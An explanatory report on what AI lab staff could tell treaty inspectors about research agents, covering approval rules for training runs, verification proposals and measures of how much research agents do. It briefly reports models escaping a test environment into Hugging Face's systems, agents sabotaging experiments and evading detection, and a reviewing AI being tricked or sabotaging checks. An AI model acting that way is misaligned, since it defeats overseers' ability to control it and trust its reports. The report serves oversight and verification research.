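# What AI lab staff could tell inspectors about the internal use of research agents

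## Why inspectors would question AI lab staff

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now hand much of their own research work to research agents. These are AI systems that carry out research tasks over many steps, such as writing code, starting experiments and analysing results, with limited human direction. Since 2025, several groups have drafted international agreements, or plans for them, that would restrict this work or the research it serves. These generally let inspectors question lab employees. No such treaty exists, but if one came into force, inspectors would need to know what employees could tell them that they could not learn from the lab's computers.

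### One task, many runs

In an ordinary case, a researcher wants to know whether extra algebra problems in the training data make a small language model better at mathematics. She describes the question to an agent, points it to the right part of the lab's code and gives it a budget of computer time. The agent writes a script that prepares the data and trains the model, then submits it to the scheduler, the software that shares out the lab's chips. This starts a run, which is any single job on the lab's computers that trains a model, tests one or tries out an idea. When the run ends, the agent reads the scores. If the model has improved on short problems but got worse on long ones, the agent changes the mix of problems and starts another run, and then another. The next morning, the researcher finds a page of results and a suggestion for what to try next.

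The researcher chose the question but not most of the runs, and she may not know how many there were. Each was an agent-launched run because an agent issued the start command, even if the scheduler logged them all under her account. The lab has many records of the night's work: the scheduler's logs, the changes to the code, the bill for the chips, and the agent transcript, which is the stored sequence of the agent's reasoning, commands and results.

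### The case for limits

The worry begins when the model being built will be the next research agent. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes two risks that concern researchers most in combination. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems take over meaningful parts of designing and training their successors, so each generation might build the next faster than people could. Misalignment means a system's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended, perhaps in ways that appear only once the system has more freedom to act. A misaligned agent that trains its successor could pass on the fault, and so quickly that people would have little time to notice.

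During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. During those days, an inspector might have questioned OpenAI's staff, received honest answers from all of them, and heard nothing about the break-in.

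On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, employees of the leading labs published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It warns that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The first count was 1,224 signatures, and *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan et al., 2026) put the number above 1,300 about a week later. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki both signed, and both companies endorsed the text.

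The letter is good evidence that many people inside the labs take the risk seriously, but much weaker evidence of how they would behave in an interview. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints a tally that compares the signatures with LinkedIn headcounts. By that tally, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Employees also take little risk by signing a statement that their employer endorses too, whereas telling a foreign inspector that their team broke a rule could be very risky.

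### What a limit could look like

The letter proposes no particular restriction. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary that AI Frontiers published the following week, proposes several, three of which apply directly to research agents.

The broadest is a ban on autonomous AI research. It would rule out the overnight sequence above, at least where the aim was a more capable model. Inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most computing power and audit whether those jobs serve capabilities research. A treaty would have to settle how much human direction is enough for research not to count as "autonomous", since a researcher who reads a summary every morning and types "continue" is directing the work in some sense.

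A cap on how long agents may work alone avoids the argument over definitions. Suppose an agent must stop after four hours until a person has reviewed its work. A timer can stop the agent but can't ensure that anyone reviews the work.

Inspectors could also prevent agents from taking certain high-stakes steps. The commentary's example is starting training runs. An agent could still write the code and propose the run, but a person would have to launch it.

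To see what checking such a rule involves, suppose a lab of 3,000 staff has signed an agreement that requires a named human to approve every training run above a set size before it starts. Smaller runs need no approval. This is somewhat looser than a ban on agents starting runs, because an agent may start a large run once a human has approved it. On a plain reading, the agreement also rules out standing approval (permission given once for a whole class of actions), because it requires a decision on every run. If a manager tells her team's agents on Monday that they may train whatever they need that week, she has broken the agreement as soon as the first large run begins.

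The most fully drafted treaty text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans. It takes a different approach, limiting training by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a run uses. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring by the treaty's authorities, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Because better methods can produce a stronger model from the same amount of computing, Article VIII also restricts research on improved training methods for general-purpose AI, decentralised training that could escape monitoring, and the design and manufacture of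 better AI chips.

Article VIII restricts research by subject, so a person who worked out a prohibited training method by hand would breach it just as much as one who had an agent do it. The clause in the invented lab concerns conduct, so an approved run can comply with it while an identical unapproved run breaches it. Inspectors would therefore ask different questions under the two kinds of rule, and they would depend more on employees under the lab's clause. The code for a run is good evidence of the run's purpose but shows little about whether a manager read the request before approving it.

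### What the proposals provide for interviews

Article IX of the MIRI draft lists interviews among the mechanisms that the treaty's technical body "could" use. The United States and China would interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics or who now work in neighbouring areas, and the interviewee's home state could oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. The same article allows for monitoring researchers' employment status and for embedding American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. It does not specify how many people inspectors may interview, what they may ask, or what happens to an interviewee who lies. Article X gives employees more protection, since it forbids retaliation against people who report violations in good faith and voids any non-disclosure agreement that would stop them from reporting.

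Another version of the text, *Article IX* from If Anyone Builds It, has an international agency conduct the interviews instead. Precedent supports the two-power arrangement, at least for a deal between two powers. In a dataset of past treaties described by Uppsala University (2026), bilateral agreements used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. There are also precedents for questioning staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview personnel at a facility, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency may interview operators when they look for undeclared nuclear material.

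*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), gives the fullest reasoning about why interviews might work. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three rely on personnel, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work. All three personnel layers exploit the difficulty a cheating lab would have in keeping a secret among a large group of people.

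Interviews can expose a violation even when no whistleblower has come forward, because an interviewee may reveal it unintentionally. If ten people have agreed on a false story, each has to tell it convincingly and consistently, including details they didn't rehearse. Baker and colleagues also expect interviews to protect the technical layers of verification, since anyone who tampers with a sensor or swaps a chip can tell inspectors about it. To avoid exposing trade secrets, they would limit the questions to a narrow scope agreed beforehand.

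The paper says that a full implementation of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, but it calls the effectiveness of interviews unclear because it depends on how well accomplices can lie. A violator could confine the work to a few carefully vetted people, and automation may reduce the number who need to know. The paper is also about verifying which models, data and code a lab used on thousands of chips over months. That is quite different from verifying whether a person approved a single run, although the reasoning about shared secrets applies to both.

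### Automated review or human inspectors

The proposals differ on how much of the checking people should do. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 mechanisms in four groups and ranks each group by priority. Interviews rank fourth of eight in the group for finding covert projects, behind whistleblowers and two kinds of intelligence gathering. They do not appear in the group for declared organisations, meaning labs that have identified themselves to the authorities and accepted monitoring. AI-assisted code review ranks first in that group, followed by full-time human auditors. In such a review, an AI system screens all code at the lab, and possibly its experiment logs and research documents, and reports only information relevant to compliance. Scher concludes that automated methods would be the best way to monitor declared labs, while interviews would be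 easy to set up.

The AI Frontiers commentary describes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the labs with read-only access to company communications, work logs, code and data on chip use. They could also walk through the data centres and question employees about their work. According to the commentary, inspections would not have to wait for new monitoring technology, because labs already log their experiments and most record employees' screens and keystrokes.

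The two approaches overlap. Scher's second choice is a resident human auditor, and whole-lab inspectors might use AI agents to search the company's data for possible violations. They differ mostly over secrecy. Scher wants software to read the data first, so that people see proprietary material only when something looks wrong. The whole-lab proposal would let rival inspectors see a great deal, on the ground that states can already steal most of it. A government that disputes this will probably reject the whole scheme. Nobody has tried either approach under a treaty. Scher calls the rankings informal, and the commentary supports its claim that spotting forbidden runs may be "largely trivial" only with argument.

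Research agents strengthen Scher's case in one respect, because their work passes through the lab's computers as text that software can search in full. A human researcher does much of her thinking in her head or at a whiteboard. But Scher also warns that inspectors must be sure that the review happens every time, that nobody has tricked the reviewing AI, and that the AI is not sabotaging the check.

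At the invented lab, a program could check that every large run of the past year has an approval entry with a name and a time earlier than the start. Interviews could not match that coverage. But even if every entry is in order, the approver may have clicked through forty requests in a minute, or an agent may have filled in the form using her credentials with her permission. A team may have split one large run into three smaller ones to stay under the set size, or moved some work to rented machines that the logs do not cover. Employees who did these things, or saw colleagues do them, could tell inspectors and suggest which records to pull. They could also explain an entry that looks damning but has an innocent cause. However, they could not give reliable totals for work that ran while they slept, and some would have reason to lie.

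Neither interviews nor logs cover sites that inspectors never enter. A commenter on the forum version of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* objected that governments would classify their most important projects and so close them to inspection. The reply was that AI chips are hard to produce in secret, so an unexplained stock of them would be grounds for pressure, as refusing inspectors access to a nuclear site would be. Such a stock would show that something is hidden, but not what the people at the hidden site are doing.

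### Testimony without a treaty

None of this has been put into practice. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Even voluntary arrangements have only been requested so far. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, a group of US state lawmakers has called on the labs to negotiate among themselves a framework for pacing development and to let third parties verify it.

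A US regulator has already demanded testimony from AI company staff, though for another purpose. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent Anthropic and OpenAI 50-page demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it also demanded that Anthropic executives testify, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Individuals at other AI companies received demands too, but an FTC spokesperson would not give details.

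The FTC is a national regulator that looks for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers and can compel answers under domestic law. A treaty inspector, possibly acting for a rival state, would ask about research that may never reach a consumer. The inspector might also question different people. Executives can answer for what a company promised and which policies it adopted, but in the lab of 3,000, an executive could know the approval rule without knowing how the night's runs were approved.

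## What different staff know firsthand

An inspector who asks staff at the invented lab whether it complies with the agreement will mostly collect opinions. A researcher might say yes because she has never heard of a breach, and a manager might say yes because she thinks her Monday instruction to the agents was enough approval. To get facts, the inspector first has to break the rule into factual questions, then find the people who know the answers firsthand.

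### From a rule to questions of fact

To check the lab's approval rule for large training runs, an inspector needs to know how large each run was, when it started, what issued the start command, who approved it and when, and what the approver had looked at. Staff can answer these questions without having a view on the treaty, but no single person is likely to know all the answers. An engineer who watches the cluster (the linked machines that hold the lab's chips) may know a run's size and start time but not who approved it.

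The vaguer a rule is, the more work an inspector must do to turn it into questions that staff can answer firsthand. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a limit from a consensus statement: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". People could disagree about whether an agent that cleans training data for the next model is improving itself. An inspector can instead ask which model the data went into, which agent prepared it, and what a person had said or typed before the agent began.

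Some suitable questions already exist. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes surveying staff about high-stakes decisions, including the launch of training runs. Respondents would tick boxes to show whether an AI system had proposed the options, drafted the decision memo or made recommendations that people adopted largely unchanged. They would also say what oversight the system had been under. A lab could add the survey to its existing sign-off for training runs, so that staff answer while they still remember the decision.

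Another survey question, about how crucial the AI system was to the decision, requires a judgement. Chan and colleagues note that researchers may have reputational reasons to play down the system's role, and a treaty would give them stronger ones. An approver can understate the system's importance more easily than she can misreport whether she opened the file.

### Done, seen, heard or inferred

Suppose a run well above the set size starts at 2:40 on a Tuesday morning, and four employees later talk to an inspector about it. The manager named in the approval entry says she clicked "approve" on Monday evening without opening the request. She is describing something she did. A cluster engineer on the night shift says he saw the job take over 4,000 chips. A researcher from another team heard from a colleague at lunch that this manager approves everything. A member of the evaluation team, who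 received the finished model on Thursday, infers that somebody approved the run because otherwise the system would have blocked it.

Only the manager and the engineer have firsthand knowledge of what they describe, but the other two have given the inspector leads. The colleague from lunch may have watched the manager at work. The evaluator's inference holds only if the system blocks unapproved runs, which the people who built it can confirm or deny.

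Agents make it easier for staff to confuse what they know firsthand with what they have read in a report. A researcher who says "the agent ran eleven experiments" has usually read this in the agent's summary. She has firsthand knowledge of the summary but not of the experiments, and she may not notice the difference until someone asks how she knows.

### What AI researchers told earlier interviewers

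In two small studies, AI researchers answered questions about automation before agents did much of the work. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers on behalf of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large industry labs, and the rest came from open-source projects, universities and a start-up. In one-hour interviews, Owen asked them to describe a typical day, predict what AI would automate within five years, and estimate how much of their own time an agent would save if it could do certain tasks.

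Participants described their typical day in concrete terms. One kept a large spreadsheet of planned experiments and when each should run, and consulted the scheduler's documentation to submit them. Another dealt with faults in large computing clusters, work that a typical research paper would leave out. But what people could describe depended on their role. Only two of the eight gave much detail on running experiments as a separate task, and those who worked on small experiments barely mentioned it. More senior participants spent less time on engineering because they had moved towards managing others.

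The estimates were much less reliable. One participant thought that an agent able to carry out well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their time, while another expected it to save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Owen calls such figures "approximate and speculative". The forecasts also now look too cautious. Six of the eight participants mostly expected AI to assist them over the next five years without fully automating any significant task. Two years later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that, under human direction, its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

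The other study, Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, had replaced every employee. The interviewees then picked a past project that had taken at least a month and estimated how long it would take in that world and how much faster the whole field would move.

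The researchers could be specific about existing practice. They explained that teams remove most bugs in small experiments before attempting large ones, and one described a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power. Their numerical estimates varied widely. One researcher thought the imagined workforce would make a project go 50% faster, while another gave 8 to 11 times faster as a conservative estimate. Estimates of the gain from sharing people and chips better ranged from 5% to somewhere between 10 and 100 times.

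The samples are tiny, and Forethought recruited through its own professional contacts. The spread in the answers is also unsurprising, because nobody has firsthand knowledge of a hypothetical company. Still, an inspector would probably learn more by asking staff what happened on a particular recent day than by asking them for percentages.

The studies offer less guidance on whether staff would talk about sensitive matters, because nobody in them had to say whether their team had broken a rule. Forethought's interviewer promised not to ask for specific details of anyone's current work, which an inspector would need. Field and colleagues later invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed, mainly about their expectations and the risks. They offered anonymity and let people skip questions.

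### Researchers and their agents

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) distinguishes two main research roles at the leading labs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and interpret surprising results, while research engineers write the code, watch experiments for crashes and fix bugs. The roles overlap, and job titles can mislead. OpenAI, for example, uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Inspectors should therefore ask people what they did last week rather than rely on their titles.

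At the invented lab, a researcher knows what question she set, what instructions and budget she gave her agents, which results she read and what she did next. She usually doesn't know how other teams get their runs approved, and she may know little about what her own agents did overnight.

Suppose she leaves four agents working on four problems at midnight. Each agent divides its problem into five parts and starts another agent, called a sub-agent, to work on each part and report back, so twenty-four agents are now running. If every sub-agent starts three runs, her account will have sixty agent-launched runs by morning. One sub-agent may decide that its trial model is too small to settle the question and submit a run above the set size. At breakfast the researcher reads four summaries, one of which mentions that a result "held at larger scale".

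OpenAI reports that a growing number of its researchers have four or more agents running at once, counting the sub-agents that their agents create.

The researcher could probably read only some of the transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, describes tests that launched tens of thousands of agents. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI.

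A researcher who reads everything an agent produces may still understand the work less well than if she had done it herself. One of Owen's participants argued that when you write the code yourself, you see all the decisions in it and keep track of them for when something goes wrong. Chan and colleagues worry that researchers who hand over this work could lose the detailed knowledge they need to identify errors. At a workshop held by Toner and colleagues, an employee of a leading lab said he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand environments, or practice settings, for training future models. He could presumably explain how he made them, but he seems very unlikely to be able to describe each one.

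The researcher can therefore honestly answer "I don't know" when inspectors ask about a run that started under her own name. She is still the best witness to what she asked for, whether the large run surprised her, and what she did after reading about it.

### Managers and executives

A research manager decides which projects get chips, answers her team's requests and, at the invented lab, approves large runs. Agents have taken over less of this work than of coding. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up a system. It also says high-level planning is a very small fraction of what its agents write. The manager can say what a request contained, how long she looked at it, and whether she ever told anyone to go ahead without asking. She may not know whether an agent wrote the request or whether someone changed the run after she approved it.

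Executives know the lab's policies, who is responsible for enforcing them, and how the company made its largest decisions. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to deploy. Some other work resumed under stronger controls. An executive could explain such a pause, but an inspector who wanted to know whether a particular job had stopped should ask the people who run the cluster.

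### Staff who run the cluster and build the agent tools

Cluster staff see jobs arrive, take up chips, crash and restart. They are likely to notice an unusually large run, or a group of chips that has disappeared from the usual displays. They know much less about what a run is for.

An episode at OpenAI in August 2026 shows the limits of chip allocation data. The company restricted work on its Astra models on 7 August, and over the following week the chips allocated to Astra fell by 59.2% in the training work it analysed. Allocation to other models rose, offsetting about 85% of the fall. This suggested that researchers had moved the chips to other work. OpenAI cited anecdotal reports from the researchers to describe what people were doing.

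Cluster and support staff may once have learned a run's purpose when a researcher asked them for help. Researchers ask them less often now that agents can troubleshoot. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with faulty experiments saw attendance decline in 2026, and one has stopped holding them. An engineer who notices an unusual job may now see only its log entry, without learning why it was run.

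The staff who build the agent tools write the software that agents use to edit code, submit jobs and start sub-agents, so they know whether that software enforces the approval rule or the rule exists only in a policy document. At the invented lab, they could say whether the scheduler rejects a large run that lacks approval, who can switch that check off, and whether an agent can act with a person's credentials. An inspector could compare their answers with a written list of what agents may do, which Chan and colleagues want labs to keep.

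Tool builders may also know where the lab's figures are incomplete. OpenAI's data cover most but not all agent use, because the tools change quickly. But someone who maintains a tool seldom sees what a particular researcher asked an agent to do with it.

### Security, monitoring and evaluation staff

Security and monitoring staff see alerts, access logs and the incidents that follow. Chan and colleagues set out what a lab should record when an agent tries to subvert research, for example by sabotaging an experiment. The record would cover what the agent attempted and when, its task and level of autonomy, how the lab detected the attempt, how serious it was and why it seems to have happened. An inspector could ask whoever handled the incident about the same points. That person can't describe undetected attempts, and there could be many because AI systems may try to avoid detection.

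Security staff also get some of their knowledge from AI. According to a company account that Toner and colleagues quote, Anthropic's security engineers give Claude error traces and documentation during an incident so it can work out what the code did. An engineer who later explains the incident to an inspector may be repeating Claude's explanation.

Evaluation staff test what models can do and check for dangerous behavior, often long before the public hears of the models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before it was announced, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. During those weeks, a tester could have told an inspector that the model existed and what it could do. Testers usually know less about how a model was trained, and they may never hear of an experimental model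 that nobody submits for testing.

### Matching facts to witnesses and records

To avoid missing a stage of the work, an inspector could start from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that economists use to break about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Epoch AI's version for AI research has more than sixty tasks in six phases:

- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
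- Design: research ideas and engineering plans.
- Build: code and datasets.
- Run: training and testing jobs, the hardware, and the service that answers users.
- Analyse: experiments, models and outside work.
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions.

Inspectors will need more than one witness for some phases. Epoch AI divides the "run" phase into monitoring jobs in progress, keeping the hardware healthy and keeping the public service reliable, and a large lab may have a separate team for each.

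Epoch AI also rates how far AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (little or no human involvement). It acknowledges that the ratings are subjective, but an inspector can turn its definitions into questions. At level 3, a human makes the decisions and combines the parts of the work. At level 4, the AI completes most of the task from a broad request, and a human supervises and approves the output. Asking staff who chose the next experiment and who put the results together would help distinguish the two levels without relying on anyone's own rating.

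The table applies the six phases to the invented lab's approval rule. The last column lists what could remain unknown even if the witness were honest and the record complete.

| Fact sought | Best-placed witness | Record that should show it | What neither would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide: whether a person approved the run before it started | The named approver | Approval entry, with its time | Whether the approver would have noticed a problem if she had read more closely |
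| Design: who set the run's size, and whether anyone split it into smaller runs | The researcher who directed the agent | Design notes and agent transcript | Why an agent split the run, if it wrote down no reason |
| Build: whether the software blocks unapproved runs | The engineer who maintains the agent tools | Code history | Private copies of the software that lack the check |
| Run: what issued the start command, and when | The cluster engineer on duty | Scheduler log | Whether the account's owner knew about the run |
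| Analyse: what the finished model can do | The evaluator who tested it | Test results | Abilities that nobody tested for |
| Communicate: who learned of the run, and when | The manager who received the report | Messages and agent summaries | Whether other people heard about it in conversation |

A second witness could fill some of these gaps. The account's owner, for instance, can say whether she knew about the run. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR says outside investigators of agent misbehaviour need to interview staff as well as read complete transcripts.

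The six phases follow the way people work now, and Epoch AI warns that future systems may make progress differently. For example, agents might not need to write a memo on their findings if they can pass results to one another another way. An inspector would then find no memo and no staff member who had read one.

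## Asking how much of the research agents do

Suppose the invented lab's agreement had a second clause limiting agents to half of the lab's research. Inspectors couldn't check compliance until the parties had agreed on which measure of research the limit applies to, though every researcher at the lab could offer an opinion on whether it complies.

In one project at Anthropic, agents did all of the research if an inspector counts experiments, but none of it if the inspector counts decisions about what to study. *When AI builds itself* describes agents that worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weaker model's performance alone and the stronger model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the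 agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

### Hours, code and who leads

OpenAI counts the hours its research agents run. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, a total that can exceed 24 hours because agents run in parallel.

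Agents therefore supply 3.1 of every 4.1 workdays, or 76% of total working time. This would also be their share of the research only if an hour of an agent's time contributed exactly as much as an hour of a person's.

The agents' share of total running time might not show how much of the research they do. In one invented example, a researcher works for eight hours while her four agents run for a combined 24.8. One agent spends twelve hours checking every few minutes whether a training run has finished. Two others spend a total of ten hours on an approach that she then drops. The fourth takes 2.8 hours to write data-cleaning code that she keeps. By running time, the agents did 76% of the day's work, though most of their hours produced nothing she used. But the code might have taken her three days to write by hand, in which case running time understates what the fourth agent did. An inspector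 would also need to know whether the lab counts the time an agent spends waiting.

The ratio also depends on OpenAI's broad definition of a researcher and its incomplete data on agent use. It is an average, so it does not describe a typical person. By OpenAI's count, the median researcher in mid-August used over $600 worth of agent computing a day at customer prices, while the top tenth used over $7,000. In a separate analysis of how agents are transforming work, OpenAI found that the heaviest 1% of daily users across the company regularly ran more than 60 agent-hours a day by June. In a team of ten at the average ratio, two such people would account for nearly half of the agents' time.

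*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive agent hours outnumbered employees' hours by 6 to 1. That would put the agents' share of working time at 86%, against 76% at OpenAI. An inspector could easily misuse this comparison. Anthropic counted only interactive agents and compared their hours with those of all its employees, including sales and legal staff, so the two figures can't show which company relies more on agents for research.

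Measuring the share of code that AI writes gives a different figure again. In May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. In a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October, the company put Claude's share of code contributions at over 90% for September. Such figures can differ partly because of definitions. Anthropic explains that its leaders' earlier estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code, whereas the 80% figure covered only lines merged to production that it could attribute to Claude. Some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools, so people wrote less than 20% by hand.

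The share of code that agents write doesn't measure how much they do of choosing problems, interpreting results or deciding when to stop. It also weights every line equally, so a thousand lines that draw charts count for more than a one-line change that makes a model learn twice as fast.

The amount of code is no easier to interpret. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, nevertheless argues from this increase that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In a simple economic model where coding and all other work matter equally and only the amount of code changes, eight times as much code yields about 2.8 times as much research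 (the square root of eight). If half of the new lines are padding, useful code has grown only fourfold and research output only doubles. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

A third kind of figure is the share of research that agents lead. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports one that Anthropic published in September. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It leaves out most of what agents do as assistants, since Claude can write all the code for a project that a person leads. What counts as "leading" also depends on where the raters draw the line between proposing the next step and deciding on it.

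These figures describe two companies, but a single lab could report all three for the same month. Agents could supply 76% of its working hours, write 90% of its code and lead 26% of its projects. The lab would then break the invented clause on the first two measures and comply with it on the third. An interviewee could truthfully give whichever figure suited the lab.

### What staff say when someone asks

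Staff answers similarly depend on the question. In an earlier survey of its employees, Anthropic found that they used Claude in 60% of their work and felt 50% more productive, yet most said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. An inspector who asked how much of the job "involves" an agent would hear a far larger number than one who asked the same employee how much they hand over completely.

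The employees also said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise, which complicates claims about time saved. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says this work would not otherwise have happened, so Claude did not save anyone four years.

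Anthropic tried to avoid this problem in a March 2026 poll. It asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model, compared with having no AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition and developers can overestimate such gains.

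Outsiders have been more doubtful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what "productivity" means. If it means how fast each person works, the author guesses that a fivefold gain would double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic had said that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the fourfold gain it had observed, or about fortyfold. The disagreement may come from the definition of productivity, the forecast of progress, or the poll itself. The post asks for credible internal measurements, since more opinions would not settle it.

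METR raised similar concerns about another Anthropic staff survey, which the company used in its February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on unpublished material, including answers to more than two dozen questions about the report. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

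METR (2026) also ran its own survey, asking 349 technical workers, including METR staff, how far AI had changed the value of their work. Value differs from speed, since a researcher who runs twenty small experiments instead of five may hardly increase the value of her work if the extra fifteen teach her little. Respondents answered the same question for three dates. They put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The apparent trend comes from a single round of answers, in which the 2025 figure relied on people's memory of a year earlier and the 2027 figure was a prediction.

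The answers were broadly consistent with one another, and METR removed only 3% of respondents for giving odd answers. This is some evidence that respondents took care, but consistent answers can still be wrong. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup it studied, perhaps because they were thinking of earlier findings about overestimation. An early look at people's public output also suggested that the highest estimates were too high. If reading a study can change someone's answer, an inspector should be wary of comparing a lab where everyone has read it with one where nobody has.

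### When METR timed the work

METR's staff probably had in mind a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, from projects they already knew well. METR decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI tools. If the developers had chosen for themselves, they would have used AI on the tasks that suited it, and comparing tasks done with and without AI would partly have measured those choices.

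Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut that time by about 20%. They actually took about 19% longer when they could use AI.

These people had just done the work, and they had no obvious reason to lie. But each did a given task only once, either with AI or without it, and had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. An employee who tells an inspector how much faster agents make her also has to imagine how long her work would take without them, and she may last have worked without them a year ago.

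The trial is a poor guide to what agents contribute now, because it tested early 2025 tools on a small group of developers who knew their code unusually well. METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but it ran into problems. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered. Its time measurements were unreliable for people who ran several agents at once, since they could be working on several tasks in the same hour.

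Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore missed work on which AI was likely to help most. METR considers its new estimate unreliable and probably a lower bound on the true gain. People could still overestimate how much AI helped them, but by early 2026 an experiment could also underestimate it.

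A newer design avoids asking anyone to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which everyone did the same job, making a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active human time. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Participants could not hold back tasks from the study, and the time limit counted only the person's hours, however long the agents ran. But the result compares two models on one task with a clear score, and does not measure the agents' share of the work with either model.

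People also misjudge how much they use a technology, even when they aren't asked to imagine life without it. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (Parry and colleagues, 2021) combined 106 comparisons of self-reported and logged use of phones, social media and similar technology. The correlation between the two was about 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. Self-reports were rarely accurate. Directing an agent is quite different from scrolling through a phone, and a researcher may remember her work better than her leisure. But an agent can also work overnight, and she would need to know what it did to report its work accurately.

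Where a log exists, it is usually a better source for amounts than people's estimates. Anthropic can say, without asking users to guess, that they spend an average of 20 hours a week with its coding tool. But 20 hours out of a 40-hour week would not mean the tool does half of a person's job.

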